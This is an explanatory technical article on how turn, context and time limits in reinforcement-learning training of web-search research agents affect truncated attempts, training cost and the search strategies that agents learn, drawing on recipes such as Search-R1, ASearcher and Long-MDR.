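# Turn limits, context limits and truncated trajectories in the training of research agents

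## What limits a research agent's training attempts, and what happens when a limit is reached?

A research agent is a language model that answers a hard question by repeatedly searching the web, reading the results and reasoning about them until it gives a final answer. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such products, and since early 2025 university and company laboratories have published many recipes for training open versions. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each question several times, a program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

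Developers cap the number of steps in a training attempt and the amount of text it may take up, because the model's input has a finite size, computing time costs money, and an agent stuck in a loop would never stop by itself. The training system stops any attempt that reaches a cap, even if the agent has not given an answer. Papers tend to give these caps a line or two in their experimental settings, but the caps determine which attempts can succeed during training, and so which search habits training can reinforce.

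### One attempt from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2025), an early recipe that many later ones copy, includes a complete attempt. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The agent reasons that it needs to identify the singer and writes a search query between two special markers. At the closing marker, the system pauses the model, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and pastes the results into the text. The results name Britney Spears. The agent reasons again, searches for Spears's birthplace and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It runs a third search, on McComb itself, which adds nothing it needs, then gives "McComb, Mississippi" as its final answer. A program finds that this exactly matches the stored answer and awards a reward of 1. An answer that did not match would have earned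 0.

A trajectory, or rollout, is the whole record of an attempt, from the question to the answer. A turn is one cycle of reasoning, tool call and tool response. Agents that work on the live web can also open a page, search within it or run code, but the cycle is the same.

This scheme scores only the final answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, that such training needs no expert demonstrations, only questions, reference answers and a reliable way to compare the agent's answers with the references. The crudest way is exact matching. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), who present an agent called DeepMiner in *Beyond Turn Limits*, instead have a language model judge whether the final answer agrees with the reference, and again award 1 or 0.

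### From a group of attempts to an update

A single score says little, because a question may be easy or hard. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in many of these recipes, deals with this by sampling several trajectories for the same question and comparing them with one another. If there are $G$ trajectories with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the group-relative advantage of trajectory $i$ is

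$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight trajectories are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right trajectory has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in the group.

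The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent wrote in trajectories with a positive advantage, and lowers it in those with a negative one. To keep each update small, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when sampled, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio has moved too far in the favoured direction. Jin and colleagues set this limit at 20 per cent either way. A further penalty discourages drift from the starting model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that this network is typically as large as the agent, and that doing without it roughly halves the memory and computation.

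The formula gives every token the agent wrote in a trajectory the same advantage. If the fragrance attempt had come from a GRPO group, training would have encouraged its unnecessary third search as much as the search that found the birthplace. Likewise, when a trajectory scores zero, training discourages its sensible searches along with whatever went wrong. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, and as Jayadas and colleagues stress, the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of its trajectories were wrong. So if a limit is so tight that no attempt at a hard question reaches an answer, and a missing answer scores zero, the agent learns nothing from that question.

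Much of the text in a trajectory comes from search results and web pages, and updating on it would train the model to predict text it didn't generate. Training recipes avoid this with loss masking, which restricts the update to the tokens the agent generated. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways with PPO, and its average exact-match score over seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it. Masked tool responses stay in the model's input, so they still count towards the limit on length.

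### The limits themselves

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, write the training objective with the two main limits in it:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad T \le T_{\max}, \quad |h_t| \le L_{\max}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with adjustable weights $\theta$, $\xi$ is a trajectory it produces, and $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's reward. $T$ is the number of turns and $T_{\max}$ is the turn limit. The context $h_t$ is the model's full input at turn $t$. In the simplest case, it contains the question and all the reasoning, tool calls and tool responses so far. $L_{\max}$ is the context limit in tokens. Each turn lengthens $h_t$, so the turn count and context length grow together until the agent answers or reaches one of the limits.

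The system enforces the constraints by stopping the trajectory, although they look like part of the mathematics. Unless the prompt mentions them, the agent can learn about them only through the scores of stopped attempts. Jin and colleagues tell the agent in their prompt that it may search as many times as it wants, but their system allows only four actions. The final answer counts as an action, so the fragrance attempt used all four with three searches and an answer. In their printed algorithm, a fourth search would have ended the attempt without an answer.

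Recipes differ in what they count toward a limit. Jin and colleagues allow four actions, which means at most three searches and an answer. *Vision-DeepResearch* (2026), which trains an agent to work with images as well as text, allows 50 turns, but one turn can contain several parallel tool calls, so the agent may make many more than 50 calls.

Many recipes also cap the tokens the agent may write in a single turn. *Vision-DeepResearch* sets the cap at 4,000 tokens within a context of 64,000, and *QUEST* (2026) sets it at 10,240. This keeps one long stretch of reasoning from using up the context, but it doesn't limit the length of the pages the agent retrieves. That requires a separate cap on tool responses, such as the 500 tokens that Jin and colleagues allow for retrieved text.

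A trajectory may also have a wall-clock time limit. *VSearcher* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each trajectory two and a half hours, because running many at once slows them all down, especially those with many tool calls. *FALCA* (2026) sets time limits per trajectory so that slow web pages do not delay the rest of the batch. Unlike the other limits, time depends partly on other people's servers, so the same sequence of searches could finish one day and run out of time the next.

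### Stopping and being stopped

A trajectory is truncated when a limit cuts it off before the agent gives a final answer. If the agent does give one, the trajectory is not truncated, even if the answer is wrong or premature. Under a 0-or-1 reward, a wrong answer and a missing answer both get a reward of 0, although an agent that answered wrongly misjudged the evidence and one that was cut off may have been on the right track.

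An attempt can end without an answer and without being truncated. The agent can emit an end-of-text token before it has answered, and Zhang and colleagues' system terminates a trajectory as soon as a response breaks the required format. Raising the limit would not help every truncated attempt. *Vision-DeepResearch* describes trajectories in which the model makes one invalid tool call after another until it runs out of turns or tokens, and a higher limit would only have allowed more invalid calls. Some training recipes score truncated trajectories as failures, while others leave them out of the update.

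How often trajectories are truncated depends on the agent as much as on the limit. Jayadas and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model under a cap of 10 turns and 8,192 tokens. At the start of training, 62 to 68 per cent of its trajectories hit the token cap, and 72 to 75 per cent produced no valid answer. The two rates had a correlation of at least 0.98 over the course of every run, so for this agent running out of tokens and failing to answer were nearly the same event. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares several training methods on an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 32 turns. Agents from two of the methods averaged about 8 searches, while agents from two others averaged only about 4 and rarely came near the limit.

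### Why the turn limit and the context limit cannot be set separately

Jayadas and colleagues report that their 10-turn cap rarely took effect, while their token cap often did. In one run, early trajectories averaged about 6.6 tool calls and 6,400 tokens, or a little under 1,000 tokens per call. At that rate, an attempt would reach the 8,192-token cap after about eight calls, before it reached the turn cap.

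Tang and colleagues measured the same thing on a much harder task, BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose short answers are very hard to find on the web. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Tool responses were typically 5 to 10 times as long as the agent's own text. With a common context limit of 32,000 tokens, the context filled after only 10 to 15 turns. Even at 128,000 tokens, most failures occurred at the context limit. In many of the cases they examined, the model had recognised that it did not yet have the answer and was trying to search further when it reached the limit.

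Most failures happen at the limit, but the limit may not have caused them all, because hard questions make for long attempts and some of those would have failed with any amount of room. However, Tang and colleagues also report that, with nothing removed from the context, the model's accuracy rose from 9.0 per cent at a limit of 32,000 tokens to 23.7 per cent at 64,000 and 30.3 per cent at 128,000. A good share of the failures at the lower limits therefore came from a lack of room. These tests used a finished model, not an agent in training, and the proportions would differ with tools that return summaries of web pages, or other output, instead of their text.

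The arithmetic is simple enough to do for any recipe. If the prompt takes $p$ tokens and an average turn adds $c$, then a context of $L_{\max}$ tokens has room for about

$$\frac{L_{\max} - p}{c}$$

turns. Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens and turns of 2,500, which is in line with Tang and colleagues' 10 to 15 turns. A 32,000-token context holds 12 turns, and is then exactly full, so an agent that spends its twelfth turn on another search has no space left in which to answer. A 128,000-token context holds about 50. A turn limit of 100 would never come into play in either, since 100 such turns need 252,000 tokens. Other turn lengths give very different results:

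| Tokens added per turn | Turns that fit in 32,000 tokens | Turns that fit in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 252 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 126 |
| 2,500 | 12 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12 |

The same calculation can show how short turns must be for an agent to reach a published turn limit before it fills the context. *SearchArt* (2026) allows up to 100 tool-call turns in a context of 128,000 tokens. If everything stays in the context and the prompt is again 2,000 tokens, an agent can reach the hundredth turn only if its turns average 1,260 tokens or fewer. For *Vision-DeepResearch*, with 50 turns and 64,000 tokens, the figure is 1,240. Both are about half of what the worked example assumes. In *Search-R1*, the agent reaches the limit on actions first. Each response and each retrieval is at most 500 tokens, so three searches and an answer take no more than 3,500 tokens, which fits with a short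 prompt into the 4,096 available.

Average context use understates how close some attempts come to the limit, because pages vary so much in length. Nong and colleagues tested an agent that keeps every tool response in a 128,000-token context. On average, it made 29.5 tool calls and ended with about 51,000 tokens, or some 1,700 per call, but one trajectory in twenty ended with more than about 120,800 tokens. *REDSearcher* (2026), another recipe for long searches, likewise reports training trajectories that often reach 128,000 tokens. The attempts closest to truncation probably include those at the hardest questions, where a success would be most useful for training.

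The length of a turn, $c$, is the easiest quantity for developers to change. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports that its web-scraping tool returns about 10,000 tokens per request, so three full pages would nearly fill a 32,000-token context. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having a separate 72-billion-parameter model read each page. The agent states what it is looking for when it opens the page, and receives only a paragraph on that point. Their recipe allows 30 tool calls in 28,000 tokens after the prompt, or about 930 tokens per call, including the agent's reasoning.

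Tang and colleagues object that summaries lose details the agent may need later, and that the summarising model is not part of the training, so the reward can never improve its choice of what to keep. Their own agent reads the original pages and drops older ones from the context as it goes. Summarising can also be slow. *SkyRL-Agent* reports that each training iteration took 2,101.6 seconds when a 32-billion-parameter summariser ran on a single GPU, and 592.1 seconds after a switch to a commercial service. A slow summariser can keep a trajectory within the context limit but make it reach the time limit instead.

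## How high have published recipes set the limits, and what do long attempts cost?

Turn limits in published recipes rose from single figures to a hundred or more within about six months of 2025. In March, *Search-R1* allowed four actions. In July, *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) allowed an agent from Alibaba up to 30 tool calls. In August, *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) set a limit of 32 turns for the smaller models in its ASearcher family of agents and 128 for the largest. Its title refers to earlier recipes, which, according to the paper, stopped at ten turns or fewer. In September, *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 100 turns in a context of 128,000 tokens.

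Since then the highest limits have hardly changed, and low ones remain in use. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that works with images as well as text, and believe their 75 turns are a first for such agents. They also mention Rufus-Air, a text recipe from September 2026 that allows up to 100 tool calls per attempt. In the same month, Jayadas and colleagues published their study of a very small model, which they capped at 10 turns.

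The last column of the table gives the limits in tests of the finished agent, and the other columns give the limits during reinforcement learning. Where a cell has several numbers, the limit rose in stages. A dash means the figure is missing, though the recipe may well have had a limit.

| Recipe | Date | Turn limit in training | Context limit in training (tokens) | Limit in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
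| *Search-R1* | March 2025 | 4 actions | 4,096 | – |
| *WebSailor* | July 2025 | 30 tool calls, stage not stated | not stated | not stated separately |
| ASearcher, 7B and 14B models | August 2025 | 32 turns | – | – |
| ASearcher, 32B model | August 2025 | 128 turns | about 10,000 per model input | – |
| *WebExplorer* | September 2025 | 50, 75, 100 turns | 64,000, 96,000, 128,000 | – |
| DeepMiner | October 2025 | 60 turns | 40,000 | 100 turns |
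| *Vision-DeepResearch* | January 2026 | 50 turns | 64,000 | – |
| *REDSearcher*, text | February 2026 | – | attempts often reach 128,000 | – |
| *REDSearcher*, images | February 2026 | 20 turns | – | 30 turns |
| *VSearcher* | March 2026 | 30 tool calls | 28,000 after the prompt | – |
| *SearchArt* | 2026 | 100 turns | 128,000 | – |
| Jayadas and colleagues | September 2026 | 10 turns | 8,192 | – |
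| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | 100 tool calls | – | – |
| *Long-MDR* | October 2026 | 25, 50, 75 turns | 128,000 | 50 turns |

### What the figures count

The turn limits are only roughly comparable, because one tool call can do very different amounts of work. In *WebSailor*, one search call can carry several queries, and one page-reader call can open several pages. In *Long-MDR*, an attempt gets zero reward if it makes more than one tool call in any turn, so a turn there means exactly one call. The conference version of the ASearcher work, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, gives the largest model's limit as 128 actions, while the earlier version gives it as 128 turns.

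Context limits need even more careful comparison, because some agents keep only part of their history in context. ASearcher's 32-billion-parameter agent can take 128 turns because its input never includes the whole history. The system discards the model's full reasoning, keeps summarised thoughts and tool calls, and includes only the latest 25,000 characters, so that no input exceeds about 10,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues' DeepMiner fits 60 turns into 40,000 tokens by dropping old tool responses. The smaller ASearcher agents, however, keep everything they have written and received in context.

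*REDSearcher* does not report a turn limit for its text version, which averaged 100.6 tool calls per attempt before reinforcement learning reduced the average to 90.1. Any limit on calls must have been above 100, and probably well above, since an average that high implies many longer attempts.

Some published limits apply to demonstrations, which are complete attempts by a stronger model. Many recipes train the agent to imitate these before reinforcement learning begins. *WebSailor* kept only demonstrations that ended in a correct answer after more than five tool calls. It also discarded any longer than 32,000 tokens, reasoning that the agent would handle long contexts less well than the stronger models. The paper doesn't give a limit for reinforcement learning. *REDSearcher* likewise discards demonstrations longer than 128,000 tokens, and its image version makes the stronger model answer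 after 20 rounds.

A length cut-off on demonstrations removes the longest successes, so the agent starts reinforcement learning without having seen a long search succeed. *WebSailor* acknowledges that its cut-off may limit the agent on harder problems. It also reports that many of the finished agent's errors came from overrunning its context. However, accuracy also tended to fall with length, so a larger context alone might not have rescued those attempts.

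### Limits in evaluation

The turn limit in evaluation can be higher or lower than in training. DeepMiner was trained with a limit of 60 turns and tested with 100, while the *Long-MDR* agent finished training with a limit of 75 and had 50 in its main tests. The same agent can score quite differently under two limits, so these choices matter when comparing published scores.

*Long-MDR* reports that LMM-Searcher, another agent that works with images, scored 42.0 per cent on a visual browsing benchmark with 30 turns and 48.3 per cent with 100. On MMSearch, where questions usually need fewer steps, the same change raised its score only from 71.0 to 72.3. The *Long-MDR* agent itself scored 35.7 per cent on a harder benchmark, BrowseComp-V³, with 50 turns and 42.3 per cent with 75. The extra turns may not explain all of that difference, because the paper mentions blocking websites that publish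 the benchmark's answers, but only for the formal tests, which produced the lower score.

### Why the early limits were low

One reason is that the early questions didn't need many turns. *WebSailor* reports that standard multi-hop questions, which require the agent to link two or more facts, typically take one or two rounds of searching. It also reports that more than half of the training questions for WebDancer, an earlier web agent, took only two tool calls and almost none took more than ten, so a limit of ten would have affected that agent very little.

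Newer training questions take longer. Liu and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet on several sets and found that it averaged 5.4 turns on WebDancer's questions, 6.5 on ASearcher's, 8.2 on *WebSailor*'s and 9.9 on their own. A limit of ten turns would cut off a large share of attempts on that last set. The hardest questions can take much longer than the average. The *WebSailor* team report that OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some of theirs, more than the 30 they allowed their own agent. A different model might need fewer calls, but the hardest questions in that training set may have been impossible to finish within the limit.

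The other reason is that most training systems collect a whole batch of attempts, update the model, and then start the next batch with the new version. The update can't begin until the last attempt has finished, so a single long attempt delays everything else. Slides for *AReaL*, a training system for reasoning models, describe a batch in which nearly every attempt takes ten minutes and one takes two hours. Most of the processors are then idle for an hour and fifty minutes.

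A simple model shows how much is lost. Suppose each attempt has a processor to itself and takes a time $d_i$. The step lasts as long as the slowest attempt, so the share of processor time in use is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}(d_1, \dots, d_N)}{\max(d_1, \dots, d_N)}$$

If 63 attempts take ten minutes each and one takes two hours, the mean is 11.7 minutes but the step lasts 120, so the processors are busy for only about 10 per cent of it. Cutting every attempt off at 30 minutes would raise that to 34 per cent and make the step four times as fast, but would leave one attempt in 64 unfinished. In practice a processor serves many attempts at once, so the figures would differ, but a low limit is tempting for the same reason.

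Large batches make the problem almost certain. If one attempt in a hundred is very long, a batch of 64 has about a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one. A batch of 512, the size that *Long-MDR* uses, has a chance of over 99 per cent.

Attempts at research questions also vary widely in length. While training ASearcher's largest agent, Gao and colleagues found that the longest attempts made dozens more tool calls than the short ones and generated up to a hundred times as many tokens. A low limit removes most of this variation, but it also removes the attempts that need many searches, which is Gao and colleagues' main objection to the earlier recipes.

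### Fifty steps of training

*WebSailor* raised the limit but kept a synchronous system, which waits for the whole batch. Its reinforcement learning ran for only 50 steps, mainly because this system was slow, according to the team. They planned to move to an asynchronous one.

DAPO, an existing method, drops groups of attempts whose rewards are all equal, since the agent learns nothing from them, and refills the batch with new questions. The agent must then finish another round of attempts, including the slow ones, before the update can start. *WebSailor* avoids this delay by filling the gaps with copies of groups from the same batch that contain both successes and failures. It also removes in advance any question that the model answers correctly in all eight attempts. This made training two to three times as fast as with DAPO's method, but the batch contains fewer distinct questions, and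 some count more than once in the update.

Even with that gain, 50 training steps is not many. Jayadas and colleagues trained their small model, which had much lower limits, for between 180 and about 310 steps. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but longer attempts allow fewer updates in a fixed amount of computing time.

### Updating without waiting

Gao and colleagues instead ran updates without waiting for attempts to finish. Their training system, which builds on *AReaL*, separates attempts from updates in two places.

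Each attempt runs independently of the others. It requests text from the servers that run the model, and search results or pages from the tool servers. It continues as soon as the reply arrives. The servers handle requests from all the attempts as they come in.

The system trains the model on finished attempts as soon as it has enough for a batch, while the unfinished attempts continue. A long attempt can therefore begin under one version of the model and end several versions later.

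Gao and colleagues explain the difference with a schedule in which the seventh attempt is extremely long. A "one-step-off" design saves some time by training on one batch while it collects the next, but the next batch still isn't complete until attempt 7 ends. Their asynchronous system trains on attempt 9, which has already finished, and can use attempt 7 in a later update. The processors that generate attempts stay almost fully occupied, so a high turn limit no longer slows down every step.

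The drawback is that no single version of the model produces the whole of a long attempt. The early searches come from an older version, which may have behaved differently from the one now being trained. GRPO partly corrects for this by comparing new and old token probabilities, but the more the model has changed since then, the less reliably the old attempt shows what the current model would do.

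Some waiting also remains within each group. A group-relative advantage needs the rewards of all the attempts at a question, so the short attempts can't contribute to an update until the longest one has a reward, but the processors can work on other questions in the meantime.

Bai, Yang and colleagues use asynchronous training in *AsyncWebRL* for agents that operate websites from screenshots. They report up to 2.9 times the training speed of the fastest earlier open synchronous system. Their tasks differ from research questions, and the figure includes gains from other improvements, such as lighter handling of the screenshots. The text version of *REDSearcher* also collects its attempts asynchronously.

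### Limits on time

A time limit is a simpler way to control the slowest attempts. It suits research agents because, unlike a turn limit, it can stop an attempt that is stuck in one turn waiting for a page that never loads.

*FALCA* combines a time limit with asynchronous collection. Each attempt alternates between a searcher and a falsifier, which challenges the searcher's findings. Falsification can take a long time, so the limit guards against long exchanges between the two as well as slow websites. The system scores the individual turns of each finished attempt while the others are still running, so scoring adds little to the length of a step.

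A given time limit is stricter when the turn limit is higher. In *VSearcher*, Zhang and colleagues allow two and a half hours for 30 tool calls, or five minutes per call. A normal attempt should rarely need that long, so this limit mainly catches attempts that have stalled or are running on overloaded servers. A much tighter limit would save more processor time, but it would start to cut off the long, productive searches that a high turn limit is supposed to allow. An asynchronous system can keep those searches, although it still needs some limit for attempts that would otherwise never end.

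### What long attempts cost

Gao and colleagues report that training their largest ASearcher agent took about 16,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 data-centre chips, or almost two years on a single chip. The agent learned to make around 40 tool calls in its longest attempts, with peaks of about 70, so even in this run attempts seldom came close to the 128-turn limit.

At the other end, Jayadas and colleagues rented a machine with four processors and paid roughly 120 to 140 dollars for a full pass through their training questions. They also set the length of each run to fit their budget. They compared three ways of scoring answers, with three runs of each, and low limits keep an experiment of that size affordable.

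*Long-MDR* gives the most detailed timings. Each training step collects 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions, on 16 processors. Collection averaged 14.8 minutes per step over the first five steps, when the limit was 25 turns, and 25.3 minutes from step 6 to step 25, when the limit was 50 and then 75. The slowest step, just after the limit rose to 75, took 36.2 minutes. These figures exclude the time spent updating the model.

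Collection for the 25 steps took a little under ten hours in total, or about 155 processor hours. That is far less than ASearcher's total, but it is for a 9-billion-parameter model and a much shorter run. It also excludes the updates, a stretch of training that the team abandoned and repeated, and the separate 27-billion-parameter model that scored the answers.

Collection time also rose more slowly than the turn limit, increasing by about 70 per cent between the early and later steps while the limit tripled. The average number of tool calls rose by about half, from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five. *WebExplorer* shows a similar gap between limit and use, as its agent averaged just over 16 tool calls by the end of training with up to 100 turns available. A high limit therefore adds less collection time than its size suggests if most attempts end early and the training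 system doesn't have to wait for the few that don't.

At every point plotted in *Long-MDR*, attempts that ended in a wrong answer had used more tool calls on average than those that ended in a right one. This is partly expected, since hard questions cause both long searches and wrong answers. It still means that a good deal of the time spent on long attempts produces no correct answer, especially early in training.

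Long attempts can also be expensive in a less obvious way. At every turn the model receives its whole context again, including everything it has already read. If a turn adds $c$ tokens and the system processes the context from the beginning each time, then $T$ turns require it to process about

$$c\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 100 turns of 1,000 tokens, that is about 5 million tokens, although the final context holds only 100,000. Servers avoid most of the repetition by storing the results of earlier processing, but the stored results are useful only if the next request reaches the server that holds them. *REDSearcher* therefore sends all the requests from one attempt to the same inference engine, and balances the load by distributing whole attempts among the engines.

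At the averages above, *Long-MDR* makes about 7,300 tool calls per training step early in training and 11,100 near the end. Calls to commercial search services cost money, and web pages often fail to load. For its early experiments, *REDSearcher* built an offline substitute for the web, with the same search and page-reading tools as the live version. It contains tens of millions of documents, including the evidence needed for every training question and plenty of irrelevant material. This makes long attempts much cheaper to collect and avoids the slow websites that make some attempts run out of time.

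## How does the limit shape what the agent learns to explore?

Gao and colleagues argue that a limit of ten turns or fewer stops an agent from learning the strategies that hard questions need. If they are right, this is a reason to allow long attempts in training, even though such attempts use a lot of compute and often end in a wrong answer. Their reasoning is sound, but the experiments only partly support it.

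### What a tight limit removes from training

A strategy that always takes longer than the limit allows never appears among the successful attempts, so training never reinforces it, even if it would have worked well under a higher limit.

Take a question that an agent would answer correctly in 20 per cent of its attempts if nothing ever cut it off, and let $f$ be the share of those successful searches that fit within the limit. Each attempt then earns a reward with probability $0.2f$, and the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is

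$$1 - (1 - 0.2f)^8$$

If only 10 per cent of successful searches fit within the limit, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 15 per cent of the time. The other 85 per cent of the time, every attempt scores zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. If 90 per cent fit, the group contains at least one success 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent it would reach without a limit.

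| Successful searches that fit | Chance that one attempt earns a reward | Chance that 8 attempts include a success | Chance that 16 attempts include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 15% | 72% |
| 50% | 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 90% | 18% | 80% | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 83% | 3% |

The last column matters because many developers test their questions before training and discard those that seem impossible. Gao and colleagues, for example, had a model try each question from two public datasets 16 times, and dropped any that it never got right. Under a tight limit, such a filter would remove most of the questions that need long searches. In the table's example, it would remove 72 per cent of them, although the agent could answer each one in a fifth of its attempts if it had enough turns.

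A tight limit also affects what the agent learns from the groups that contain a success. Suppose the agent uses a quick strategy in half of its attempts and a thorough strategy in the other half. The quick strategy is right 4 per cent of the time and always fits within the limit, while the thorough strategy is right 36 per cent of the time and never fits. Without a limit, the agent would be right in 20 per cent of attempts, and a tenth of those successes would fit, as in the first row of the table. Under the limit, only the quick strategy earns a reward. If the system scores cut-off attempts as failures, training moves the agent towards the quick strategy until it uses nothing else.

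Training with the low limit would cut the agent's success rate, when tested without a limit, from 20 per cent to 4, whereas training with a high enough limit would raise it towards 36 per cent. The developer using the low limit might well conclude that training was working, because the success rate in training would double from 2 to 4 per cent.

Real agents are more flexible than this, because they can learn to write better queries or do more in each turn, so that a long search fits within the limit. A tight limit could therefore make agents more efficient as well as hastier, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

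### ASearcher's evidence

Gao and colleagues illustrate their argument with a question from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for general assistants. The agent must identify a species whose genus is named after Copenhagen, find a 2021 article that the species' Wikipedia page cites, locate papers by two people, and compare the animals that all these sources mention to reach the answer, mice.

Search-R1-32B, an agent from the early recipe with a limit of four actions, put too many unknowns into each query and drew conclusions that its search results did not support. The largest ASearcher agent, which had up to 128 turns in training, split the question into precise searches and listed the candidate answers on each page. After finding the right answer, it used more turns to check it. An agent limited to four actions has little chance to learn to check its answers, because on a question like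 this one it runs out of actions before it has an answer to check.

Gao and colleagues also tried a third agent, Search-o1, which uses prompting alone, with no training in search. It runs on QwQ-32B, the reasoning model from which they trained their own largest agent. Search-o1 made many tool calls and reached the right article and papers, but it missed the key information and settled on a wrong answer. This complicates the argument, because QwQ-32B could evidently search at length without any training under a high limit. It did badly at reading accurately and checking its own conclusions.

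The ASearcher agent did search for longer as training went on, but it is unclear by how much. The abstract of the paper's latest version, from October 2025, mentions more than 100 tool calls and 400,000 output tokens. The section on training dynamics gives only the 40 calls mentioned earlier, which the agent reached at step 200, along with peaks of 70 calls and a maximum of over 150,000 tokens. The two sets of figures may describe different points in the run, since the second stage of training seems to begin at about step 200. Words such as "however" and "wait", which suggest that the agent is reconsidering something, also became more frequent.

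The first stage used questions of mixed difficulty, some of which needed only a few tool calls. For the second, Gao and colleagues kept only questions that needed at least five calls. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts on GAIA and two other sets of search questions. The figures for the agent before training are its accuracy after training minus the gains the paper reports.

| Agent | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch | Frames |
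|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-32B | 28.6 | 19.5 | 44.1 |
| ASearcher's largest agent, before training | 43.7 | 28.7 | 59.9 |
| After the first stage | 52.8 | 42.1 | 70.9 |
| After the second stage | 58.7 | 51.1 | 74.5 |

Reinforcement learning therefore added 15.0 points on GAIA, 22.4 on xBench and 14.6 on Frames, although a figure caption gives the Frames gain as 15.6. The abstract of the conference version, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, gives a slightly lower final GAIA score of 58.1. The version of GAIA used here has only 103 questions, so each question is worth about a point.

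These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the turn limit, because the starting model, the training data and the tools also changed. Before any reinforcement learning, the ASearcher agent already had about half of its final 30-point lead over Search-R1-32B on GAIA, about half of its lead on Frames, and a little under a third of its lead on xBench. The two agents also trained on different questions. Gao and colleagues gave every agent the same tools in these tests, but Search-R1 had trained with only a search engine, while ASearcher had also trained with a browser.

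The second stage is more informative. The paper gives a single limit of 128 turns for the whole run, so the agent's gains between the two stages (5.9 points on GAIA, 9.0 on xBench and 3.6 on Frames) must have come from harder questions and more training. The gains may still have depended on the high limit, because a question that needs five tool calls would always have scored zero under a limit of four actions.

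Gao and colleagues trained their smaller agents, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, under a limit of 32 turns. The agents came to make about six search queries per attempt, which is more than the four *Search-R1* permits but would fit within a limit of ten. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored higher than the Search-R1 agent of the same size, averaging 58.0 against 54.3 on a measure of word overlap across seven question sets. This is evidence against a limit of four, but it is little evidence about a limit of ten. Spare turns alone were also not enough to ensure that an agent learned to use web pages properly. The 14-billion-parameter agent learned to do so late in training, but the smaller one never did.

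Gao and colleagues also made the trained 32-billion-parameter agent use tools for a minimum number of turns before answering. Its average accuracy over GAIA, xBench and Frames rose as they raised the minimum. They conclude that complex tasks need long searches, which seems right for this agent. But they varied the minimum only after the agent had trained with a limit of 128 turns. An agent trained with a limit of ten might have gained as much from the extra turns, or it might have wasted them.

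### Changing only the training limit

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* describes an experiment that trains an 8-billion-parameter model several times on the same 9,000 questions, changing only the turn limit. The limits are 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, and each resulting agent is tested under all four. The experiment is repeated for four training methods, including *Search-R1*, which rewards only the final answer, and GiGPO and IGPO, which also give credit for individual steps. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer when the test limit equals the training limit.

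| Training method | 4 turns | 8 turns | 16 turns | 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 44.3 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 42.3 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 44.9 |

With three of the four methods, the agent with the tightest limit did best. The fourth, Tree-GRPO, scored around 44 per cent whatever the limit. These results seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose questions were much harder. According to the paper, eight searches are almost always enough for the easier questions used here, and the best agent averaged only 1.7. In the terms of the earlier example, nearly all successful searches already fitted within four turns, so a higher limit could add almost no successes and could only let weaker attempts wander for longer.

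The token limit may have contributed too. The experiments limit responses to 4,096 tokens by default and change one setting at a time, so the agents allowed 32 turns probably had no more tokens than those allowed four. If search results count towards the limit, as they do in many training systems, an agent using 500 tokens per turn would run out after about eight turns.

The scores also don't fall steadily as the limit rises. The *Search-R1* method did worst at 16 turns and partly recovered at 32. Its 16-turn agent averaged 2.5 searches, compared with 4.0 for its 8-turn agent. The paper attributes the poorer results to unstable training on long attempts. There appears to have been one training run per limit, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

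The averages of about 8 and 4 searches mentioned earlier come from the paper's main text, which puts Search-R1 and IGPO at about 8. But its detailed tables give 5.4 for Search-R1, 2.2 for IGPO and 1.4 for GiGPO. By either count, the agents left most of their 32 turns unused.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents learn from repeated interaction, using three small game-like tasks and a simulated online shop. Its main experiments all use a limit of 5 turns and 10 actions, so they cannot show what a different limit would do. The paper does recommend letting the agent take several actions per turn, which allows more interaction within a fixed number of turns.

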